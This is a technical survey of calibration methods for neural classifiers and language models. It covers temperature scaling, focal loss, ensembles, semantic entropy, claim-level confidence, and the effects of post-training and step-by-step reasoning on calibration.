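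Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) found that many methods, including label smoothing and mixup, improve calibration but make a network's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting a classifier's errors.

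The case against focal loss is weaker than the case against label smoothing. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its ECE before temperature scaling, which favours settings that leave little for temperature scaling to improve. For the news articles they chose γ = 5, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.2%. With γ = 1, focal loss gave the best result on that dataset after temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues used larger networks and a γ that varies between examples, and their results also contradict the objection to focal loss.

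Some later methods try to keep the lost information. *Selective Learning* (2024) varies the penalty between examples so that confidence falls only on hard ones. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, keep ordinary log loss and add a penalty when the network gives different probabilities to training examples that it represents similarly. Their analysis shows that this can reduce errors that differ between these similar examples but not overconfidence that they share, which temperature scaling can fix. Consistent with this, the method's raw ECE was not especially good, but after temperature scaling the method had the lowest log loss of all the training methods tested in seven of eight image and tabular settings.

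Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, train the correction map together with the network instead of in a separate step. Both use the same data and loss, but the map learns more slowly. On three image datasets, this generally matched or beat fitting the same kind of map afterwards. Slowing down the network's own last layer worked about as well as adding a map. The method needs no held-out data for fitting, but someone still has to choose the slower learning rate.

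### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, each of M networks starts from different random weights and trains on all the data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average,

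p(y | x) = (1/M) · Σ p_m(y | x).

On ImageNet, using an ensemble of five networks instead of one cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and log loss from 0.959 to 0.809. With ten networks, they fell only slightly further, to 18.7% and 0.789. Log loss depends on both accuracy and calibration, so these results do not show how much calibration improved.

Averaging lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree. Near the training examples, the data largely determine what a trained network outputs, so the networks give similar answers. Far from them, functions that fit the data equally well can differ, and which one a network learns depends on its random start. Disagreement therefore reveals missing knowledge, even when each network is confident. If five networks all give "cat" a probability of 0.95, the average is also 0.95. If three give "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, and the other two give the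 reverse, the average for "cat" is only 0.59.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. The ensemble's probabilities spread out more across the digits as the researchers added networks, which is appropriate because no digit is the right answer.

An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities can never be more confident than its members are on average, because no member gives any class more than its own highest probability. Accuracy usually rises at the same time, since errors partly cancel. Averaging therefore corrects for overconfident members, but calibrated members produce an underconfident ensemble. For example, if three yes/no classifiers are each right 80% of the time, always have confidence 0.8, and make independent errors, their average is right 89.6% of the time. Its confidence is 0.8 when all three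 agree and 0.6 when they don't, or 0.70 overall. Real networks share many errors, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is smaller.

A temperature below one, fitted to the averaged probabilities, can correct an ensemble's underconfidence. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) notes that temperatures can be fitted before or after averaging. Fitting them afterwards is safer, because averaging members that are already calibrated makes the result underconfident.

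### Cheaper approximations

Ensembles resemble Bayesian prediction, which averages over all possible weights θ in proportion to their probability given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ.

This integral can't be computed exactly for a real network, so several methods approximate it. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this during prediction and averages the outputs of many runs of a single network. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for every weight, then samples networks from them. The Laplace approximation places a bell curve around the trained weights, narrow where small changes would raise the loss sharply. In the solvable two-layer model of Clarté and colleagues, the Laplace approximation always lowers confidence without changing the network's error rate.

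The approximations need less storage than an ensemble but are often less effective. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles beat Monte Carlo dropout on accuracy, log loss and Brier score for digits and house numbers when both methods averaged the same number of predictions. Dropout also produced high-confidence predictions for some of the letters.

### Images unlike the training data

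Averaging should be most useful when the inputs change after training. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* with ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and fitted the temperature on clean images only. The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the corrupted test sets, in per cent.

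| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 |
| Fitted temperature | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped much less as the images got worse, removing nearly half of the calibration error on ImageNet at the lower quartile but only a fifth at the upper one. A temperature chosen for clean images stays the same when accuracy drops, whereas ensemble members tend to disagree more. Size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain.

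Ensembles have limits too. On CIFAR-10 their upper-quartile ECE was still 11%, and under mild corruption the fitted temperature did slightly better. In a test on advertising data with randomly altered categories, median ECE was 9.7% for the ordinary network, 10.0% for the ensemble and 11.3% with a fitted temperature, though the ensemble had the best Brier score. Variational inference did best on corrupted digits, but Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty making it work on larger datasets.

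Later work has confirmed that corruption harms calibration but has revised the conclusion that calibration on clean data is a poor predictor of calibration on other data. Ovadia and colleagues drew that conclusion from comparing methods applied to the same network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared different architectures and found that those best calibrated on clean images were also the best calibrated on a range of altered ones. For some newer model families, calibration declined so slowly that the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem. The underconfident classifiers that Hekler and colleagues studied in 2025 further complicate the case for ensembles, because averaging can only lower their confidence.

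### When the extra training is worth its cost

Fitting a temperature takes one pass over the held-out data and works on a network that someone else has trained. Changing the labels or the loss requires retraining, and *h-calibration* (2025) lists lower accuracy and weak theoretical guarantees as further drawbacks. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much storage and five times as much compute to train and run. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network but runs it many times.

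If later inputs will resemble the held-out data, better calibration alone rarely justifies the extra training. On CIFAR-10, focal loss with temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by less than half a percentage point compared with ordinary training with temperature scaling, a difference too small to detect reliably with a test set of a few thousand images. The larger gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet may justify a new loss if the developer is going to train the network anyway. A lack of held-out labels is a poor reason to choose label smoothing or focal loss, because developers also need labels to choose the strength of these methods, and Wang and colleagues found that small changes in strength could greatly increase ECE.

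There is little evidence on large pretrained models. Both comparisons from 2026 rely mainly on ResNets and small images. Horowitz and Gal ran the closest test, on product reviews. They applied their penalty only to a small classifier on top of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019 that had been fine-tuned and then frozen. Their method's gains were smaller there, and other training methods had a lower log loss. A model that sees each training example about once has little of the overfitting that softer labels and focal loss counteract, though fine-tuning on a small dataset can bring it back.

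The case for ensembles is strongest when inputs are likely to change, new labels are slow to arrive and confident errors would do serious harm. Ensembles also improve accuracy, which temperature scaling does not. Mixup can also be worth using for its accuracy gains, and it may improve calibration too. With any of these methods, it makes sense to fit a temperature after training and then compare the methods by log loss or Brier score, on data that includes the kinds of change expected in use.

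## What is a language model's confidence in an answer?

The corrections and training methods described so far start from one probability per class. A language model that replies in free text doesn't supply such a number, because it divides the probability of one answer among many strings. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and its possible replies have these made-up probabilities:

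| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.20 |
| Other wordings of Paris | 0.07 |
| "Lyon" | 0.08 |

Under the classifier's definition, the model's confidence would be the highest probability, 0.40. But the model answers Paris 92% of the time, and the 0.40 only measures how often it uses the one-word reply. An instruction to answer in one word could raise that figure to 0.92 without changing how often the model is right. In a medical example from Dixon (2026), *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt. The most probable phrase changes, but the total probability of answers that call the case urgent is 0.60 both times.

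The most probable string can express the less probable answer. If three wordings of Paris have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, and "Lyon" has 0.35, the most probable string is "Lyon", although the model would answer Paris 65% of the time.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore define the probability of a meaning c, given a question x, as the sum over all strings s that express it:

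p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every s in c.

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ strings of six tokens alone. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that the Brier score was impractical for free text and evaluated their method by AUROC instead. Later researchers estimate the sum by sampling. If 92 of 100 sampled replies say Paris, the probability of that answer is about 0.92.

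### Longer answers have lower probabilities

Each additional token multiplies a string's probability by a number below one. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and forty such tokens give 0.015. A long correct answer can therefore have a far lower probability than a short wrong one.

A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the N token probabilities,

per-token probability = exp((1/N) · Σ log p(token)),

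which gives 0.9 for both strings. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has little theoretical justification. It assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, and it can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes "The capital of France is Lyon" in six tokens, with a probability of 0.05 for "Lyon" and 0.99 for each of the others. The whole string has a probability of 0.048, but the per-token figure is 0.60. The one-word reply "Lyon" would have scored 0.05 on both measures.

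### Six sources of confidence

Researchers get a confidence from a language model in six main ways, which differ in how much computation and how much access to the model they need.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an option letter | Token probabilities | One run of the network |
| String probability, whole or per token | Token probabilities | None beyond generating the answer |
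| Asking whether the answer is true | Token probabilities | One more short run |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens |
| Sampling and grouping by meaning | Text only | Often ten to fifty answers, plus comparisons |
| Probe of internal activations | Activations, and labelled questions for training | Almost none after training |

Lettered options avoid the problem of different wordings, because each answer has a single label. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with its lettered options and measured the probability of each letter as the next token. These probabilities only compare the listed options, so a high probability for B may mean only that B is more plausible than A, C and D. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse,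 and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also turned free-text answers into questions of this kind. They sampled an answer, showed it to the model as a proposed answer to the original question, and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "A". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration.

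Models of every size were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were their own than when they came from smaller models, perhaps because the mistakes a model makes are the ones it rates as plausible. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped considerably on short answers, but less on code and mathematical word problems. This method also requires generating the extra answers.

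Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained models to do this for arithmetic in 2022, according to Kadavath and colleagues. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports a 2023 finding by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues that numbers work at least as well as phrases such as "very uncertain". The method works with any chatbot, but the number is itself generated text and need not match how often the model would give the same answer again. Dixon points out that the number may reflect rounding or conventions for following instructions.

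Even recording stated confidence involves choices. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write "Confidence: X%" with each of fifty answers to a question, and averaged the numbers. If they couldn't find a number in a reply, they recorded its confidence as 100%. This makes an overconfident model look more overconfident than it is whenever it leaves the number out.

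A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the activations of the final layer. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier used a version that took more compute, in which they added an output to the model and retrained the whole network to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled thirty answers to each training question. If twenty were right, the training data contained twenty copies of the question labelled as known and ten as unknown, which gives a target of 0.67.

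Probes often fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia and tested it on story completion, its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Adding story completion to the training lowered the score to 0.11. A probe that reads the activations before the model has answered also can't distinguish different answers to the same question, as Xia and colleagues showed with a sensitivity test.

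### Grouping answers by meaning

Sampling measures how often a model gives an answer, whatever the wording. The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
2. Compare each answer with one member of each existing group. If each of the two implies the other in the context of the question, they mean the same and the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
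3. Estimate the probability of each group, either by counting its answers or by adding up their string probabilities and dividing by the total for all groups.

A second language model compares the answers in pairs. Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, usually far fewer because many fall into the same group. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid pairwise comparisons by having another model reduce each reply to a short standard answer.

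Suppose ten sampled replies to "What is the capital of Australia?" are all worded differently but fall into three semantic classes.

| Semantic class | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 |

The semantic confidence is the share of the largest class, 0.6. The semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over all the classes:

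SE = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)
= −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1)
= 0.90.

The entropy would be zero if all ten replies meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if no two did. Without grouping by meaning, the entropy of these ten replies would also be 2.30, because no two strings are identical.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict a model's mistakes, using 30 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of ungrouped strings, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for the probe. Counting answers worked about as well as adding string probabilities, so the method also works for models that supply only text. The six models dated from 2023 and had at most 70 billion parameters. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for current models.

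The procedure sometimes groups answers incorrectly. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their groupings by hand and found 92.7% accuracy on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied text. Whether a grouping is wrong can depend on what the person asking wanted to know. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year doesn't imply the full date, so the procedure put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

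Semantic confidence also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperatures near zero, almost every sample is the same, so semantic confidence is close to 1 whatever the model's probabilities were. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, but measuring the model's own distribution requires sampling at 1, as Nakkiran and colleagues do.

A more basic limitation is that semantic confidence measures only agreement among a model's answers. If training data contains a common misconception, the model may repeat it in all ten samples, giving a semantic confidence of 1 and an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe their method as detecting confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

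### Confidence in one answer and spread over all of them

In the Australian example, the model's confidence in Sydney is 0.3 and its confidence in Canberra is 0.6. The entropy of 0.90 is for the question as a whole, so it is the same whichever answer the model gives. Two questions can have the same semantic confidence but different entropies. If six of ten samples agree and the other four share one alternative, the entropy is 0.67. If those four all differ from one another, it is 1.23.

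Only confidence can be calibrated directly, because an entropy of 0.90 isn't a probability and can't be compared with a frequency. Hu and colleagues note that researchers therefore usually judge measures of spread by how well they rank questions, for example with AUROC. A program can use confidence to choose between candidate answers or decide whether to accept one. It can treat a wide spread as a reason to search for more information or ask a person, unless the question has many right answers.

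### Choosing and scoring on different samples

The semantic confidence of 0.6 for Canberra is probably a little too high, because the same ten samples were used both to select the answer and to score it. An answer that happens to come up more often than usual in the samples is more likely to be selected, and its inflated share is then used as its confidence.

This bias can be large with few samples. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45. In five samples, the share of the more frequent answer averages 0.69. It is never below 0.6, since one of the two answers must come up at least three times.

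The Sem-ECE framework, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, deals with this by splitting the samples:

1. Sample n + m answers to a question and group them all by meaning.
2. Take the most frequent class among the first n as the model's answer.
3. Take the share of that class among the other m as its confidence.
4. Check the answer against the reference answer, and compute ECE over all questions.

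If Canberra came up four times in the first five samples and twice in the other five, the model's confidence in it would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. A single split this small is very noisy, so Wang and colleagues drew fifty answers per question and averaged over ten random splits into halves.

The held-out share is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the chosen answer, but that answer is not always the model's most probable one. In the example with 0.55 and 0.45, five samples select the less probable answer 41% of the time, so the held-out confidence averages 0.51, slightly below the highest probability of 0.55. Reusing the samples gives 0.69, which is far above it. Both errors shrink towards zero as the number of samples grows.

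Wang and colleagues compared the two estimates for five commercial models on three sets of questions. Splitting the samples lowered ECE in all fifteen combinations, but by only 0.006 to 0.020. On questions where the two leading answers were nearly tied, the reduction was usually about 0.05.

The models were overconfident, so any estimate that reports less confidence will tend to lower their ECE, whether or not the measurement is more accurate. According to the researchers' theory, with fifty samples the held-out estimate is closer to the true calibration error only if the probabilities of the top two answers differ by less than about 0.09. If they differ by between about 0.09 and 0.2, the held-out estimate overshoots and reusing the samples is more accurate. Above that, the choice hardly matters. Splitting is therefore most useful when samples are few and the top answers are close.

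### Splitting long replies into claims

A biography of ten sentences may contain thirty facts, some true and some false, so a single confidence for the whole text isn't very informative. Researchers have a language model split the text into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. They give each claim a confidence, check whether it is true, and compute the usual calibration measures over the claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* used GPT-4o to split replies into claims and check them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

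Measuring calibration over whole replies can hide errors in the confidence of individual claims. Suppose a reply contains five claims with confidence 0.9, of which two are true, and five with confidence 0.5, all of them true. The average confidence is 0.7 and seven of the ten claims are true, so the reply looks perfectly calibrated, although the confidence is far too high for the first five claims and far too low for the other five.

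P(True) and stated confidence work for a claim much as they do for a short answer. Sampling is harder because a second biography may not mention the claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares two ways to handle this. Suppose that, of ten further replies, four support a claim, one contradicts it and five don't mention it. One way counts those five as not supporting the claim, which gives a confidence of 4/10, or 0.4. The other ignores them, which gives 4/5, or 0.8.

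Lowering confidence in a claim when replies omit it gave a lower ECE than ignoring those replies in all nine combinations of model and question set in the main comparison. On biographies by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, ECE was 10.0% with the first method and 37.4% with the second. This is probably because a model seldom invents the same detail twice. But a true, minor fact also gets low confidence if most replies omit it.

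Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by asking about each claim directly. A language model writes questions to which the claim could be the answer, and the original model answers each question three times. The claim's uncertainty score is the semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this score detected false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. The method requires several extra questions and answers for every claim in the reply.

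Splitting a text into claims can change its meaning. "The bridge was the longest in Europe until 1998" may be true, but the shorter claim "The bridge was the longest in Europe" omits the date and may mislead a checker. Keeping every qualification in one claim avoids this, but then a single verdict must cover several facts. *TriQua* (2026) describes this as a basic trade-off between small claims and the context needed to check them. *ElementCheck* (2026) found that language models sometimes split text too finely or changed its meaning.

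These errors may be rare in simple texts. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 replies by hand. Only one claim misrepresented the reply, and another 13 (3.2%) were impossible to understand without the surrounding text. The second problem matters most for methods that turn each claim into a question, because a question about an unnamed "he" can't be answered.

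Even when a text is split into claims accurately, the number of claims is partly arbitrary, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that this number changes the text's factuality score. Suppose a reply has one true sentence and one false one. If each counts as one claim, half of the claims are true. If the true sentence is split into four claims, 80% are true. The split affects calibration measures in the same way, because a sentence that yields more claims gets more weight. Results from two studies are therefore comparable only if both split their texts in the same way.

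The checking step adds its own errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its checker tended to accept claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of the parts, and that out-of-date search results could cause mistakes about facts that change over time. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved the final verdict if each part had its own evidence and a reliable label, but could leave it unchanged or make it worse if the labels were noisy.

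A checker's mistakes also distort measured calibration. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a model that makes only true claims, each with a confidence of 1, will appear to have an ECE of 0.05. Comparing a sample of the checker's verdicts with human verdicts shows how much of the measured gap between confidence and accuracy could come from the checker.

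## How well calibrated are language models before any correction?

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed nine later release reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none of them included calibration results. Most evidence on newer models therefore comes from outside researchers.

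Calibration can differ greatly even between two models from the same company. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### From free text to a classifier

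Pre-training scores only the prediction of the next token, never the meaning of a whole reply. Nakkiran and colleagues studied whether base models are nevertheless calibrated when they answer in free text.

They turn a language model into a classifier by assigning each reply to a semantic class. A second language model shortens full-sentence replies and, on factual questions, groups short answers that mean the same thing, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". For most mathematics answers, a program extracts the final number or formula. They process the reference answer the same way.

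The model counts as right if its largest class contains the reference answer. The calibration test compares the model's semantic confidence with how often it is right.

### The easy gain in log loss

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its log loss by multiplying the probability of every string in the largest class by 0.643 and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. The largest class would then have a probability of 0.6 and all the others together 0.4. On the 60% of questions where the largest class is right, log loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, it falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average change is

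0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023.

The model needs no new facts for this, and it doesn't need to know which of its answers are wrong.

More generally, let c be the confidence in the largest class and a the frequency with which it is right. Multiplying the probabilities in that class by e^τ and rescaling changes the average log loss by

ln(1 − c + c · e^τ) − aτ.

This expression is convex in τ and its slope at τ = 0 is c − a, so leaving the probabilities alone is best exactly when c = a. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any rule that sorts strings into classes, semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers log loss. They also prove a version for nearly calibrated models, which extends the general theorem on the link between loss and calibration from classifiers to text.

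### Why the model must predict its own answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to adjust its probabilities from the first word on and can't rescale whole strings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia has a semantic confidence of 0.7 in Canberra and needs to lower it to 0.6. The correct multiplier for the probability of each possible next word is 1 − 0.357g, where g is the probability that the reply will say Canberra if that word comes next.

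| First word | Old probability | g | Multiplier | New probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the reply begins "The capital of Australia is", the same rule lowers the probability that the next word is "Canberra" from 0.7 to 0.6. The total probability that the model answers Canberra is now 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60.

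To make this adjustment, the model needs g for each possible next word and its overall confidence of 0.7, which determines the size of the correction. It must have both before it writes anything. Both concern only what the model is likely to answer, not what the right answer is.

The full explanation has three steps, and only one of them has a complete proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Semantic confidence is calibrated exactly when no reweighting of the largest class lowers log loss | Full proof |
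| A base model has already made every easily learned change that would lower its log loss | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| The reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict its own spread of answers | Proof that a small circuit could compute it, but not that training would find it |

The conjecture leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, because they can usually predict what kind of answer they are about to give. Models trained on rewards or preferences may not be, because that training doesn't minimise log loss. Step-by-step reasoning may also break calibration, because a model often can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem.

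### More than 650 evaluations

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations of open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested base and post-trained versions on four sets of questions, one of school mathematics, one of mostly competition-level mathematics, one of trivia, and one of factual questions selected to be hard for OpenAI's earlier models. The models had to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 replies per question at a temperature of 1. They measured calibration with SmoothECE at a fixed width of 0.05, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the version that sets the width automatically.

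Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Answering in a sentence instead of a phrase made little difference. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, although earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that they were. A small model gets more answers wrong, but its sampled answers also vary more in meaning, so its semantic confidence is lower too.

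### Overconfidence after preference training

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Rewarding correct answers can cause this. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model's leading answer is right 60% of the time and its runner-up is right the other 40%. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the leading answer, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours always giving the leading answer, which raises semantic confidence to 1 while accuracy is only 60%, whereas log loss would favour the 60/40 split.

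Three versions of Mistral 7B allowed a closer comparison of training methods. The first is the base model. The second was trained further on example instructions and answers, again using log loss. The third was then trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. Only the third was significantly miscalibrated. That fits the theory, but it is a single family of small models. The theory implies only that nothing in preference training prevents miscalibration, not that such training must cause it.

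### Underconfidence after step-by-step reasoning

Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics problems. They were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject itself didn't cause the underconfidence.

This happens because the study takes the most frequent answer as the model's answer and uses its share of the replies as the semantic confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 replies to a problem reach 18, the right result, and the other 20 contain errors that lead to a dozen different wrong numbers. The chosen answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6. If most problems follow this pattern, the chosen answer is right almost every time, while semantic confidence averages far less than 1. Nakkiran and colleagues call this a weak plurality.

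The underconfidence therefore applies to an answer chosen by vote. In this example, a single reply is right 60% of the time, so 0.6 is an accurate confidence for it. The model could lower its log loss by concentrating its probability on 18, but it would have to predict before it started reasoning that 18 would be its most frequent result.

Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on the harder problems. Reasoning and post-training can therefore affect calibration in opposite directions.

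### Testing the mechanism with an adapter

According to the theory, calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, which researchers can test without knowing the correct ones. Nakkiran and colleagues ran this test on school mathematics with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 50 replies per question and kept only the final answers. They then added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to each model and trained the adapter to produce those final answers directly from the question. For replies with step-by-step reasoning, the adapter had to predict the answer that the reasoning would reach.

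They compared the adapter's predictions for new questions with the model's actual spread of answers. Across the five models and three answer styles, models were well calibrated when their spread was easy to predict. The spread was hard to predict, and calibration error was high, when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, which could differ in other ways too. The smallest model is stronger evidence of a link, because size and answer style alone would not have singled it out.

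The researchers list several limits. They tested only four sets of questions and one kind of confidence, which takes a lot of computation because it requires many samples. The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training data. It gives no reason to expect calibration on questions about common misconceptions, where the text a model learned from may be systematically wrong. Every prompt also contained five worked examples, so the results provide little evidence about how a base model would respond to a question without them.

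### Studies that disagree about post-training

Post-training also harms calibration in newer models on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. It tested the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and in the usual chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. The table shows ECE, calculated from the probabilities of the option letters.

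| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The chat format added another 0.027 to ECE, a small part of the total increase.

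Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found the opposite for Qwen3. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, including base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 at several sizes. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions on all three measures of confidence, which were the per-token probability of the whole response, the model's own numerical statement of its confidence, and another language model's score for how certain the response sounded.

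None of the three is the probability of the chosen option. The per-token figure is an average over a short explanation as well as the answer, so it partly reflects how predictable the wording is. The other two require the model to follow instructions about how to express doubt, which base models are not trained to do. Post-training could therefore distort a model's answer probabilities while making it better at reporting uncertainty on request.

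Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence, and the post-trained versions still did worse. But they asked about each of the four options separately, and three of these are always wrong. A model that states high confidence in every option does badly on such a test, even if its confidence in the option it would have chosen is reasonable. The disagreement is therefore partly about which confidence to measure, and a general claim that post-training harms or helps calibration is hard to interpret unless it specifies which one was measured.

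### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

Many commercial models provide only text, so researchers often study the confidence that models state in their answers. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publicly registering their planned analyses. Across all the sets, the models stated a confidence of 88% on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

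Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and it appears in people too. It arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. A model whose confidence is always 80%, for example, is overconfident by 20 points on questions it gets right 60% of the time and underconfident by 15 points on those it gets right 95% of the time. But logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

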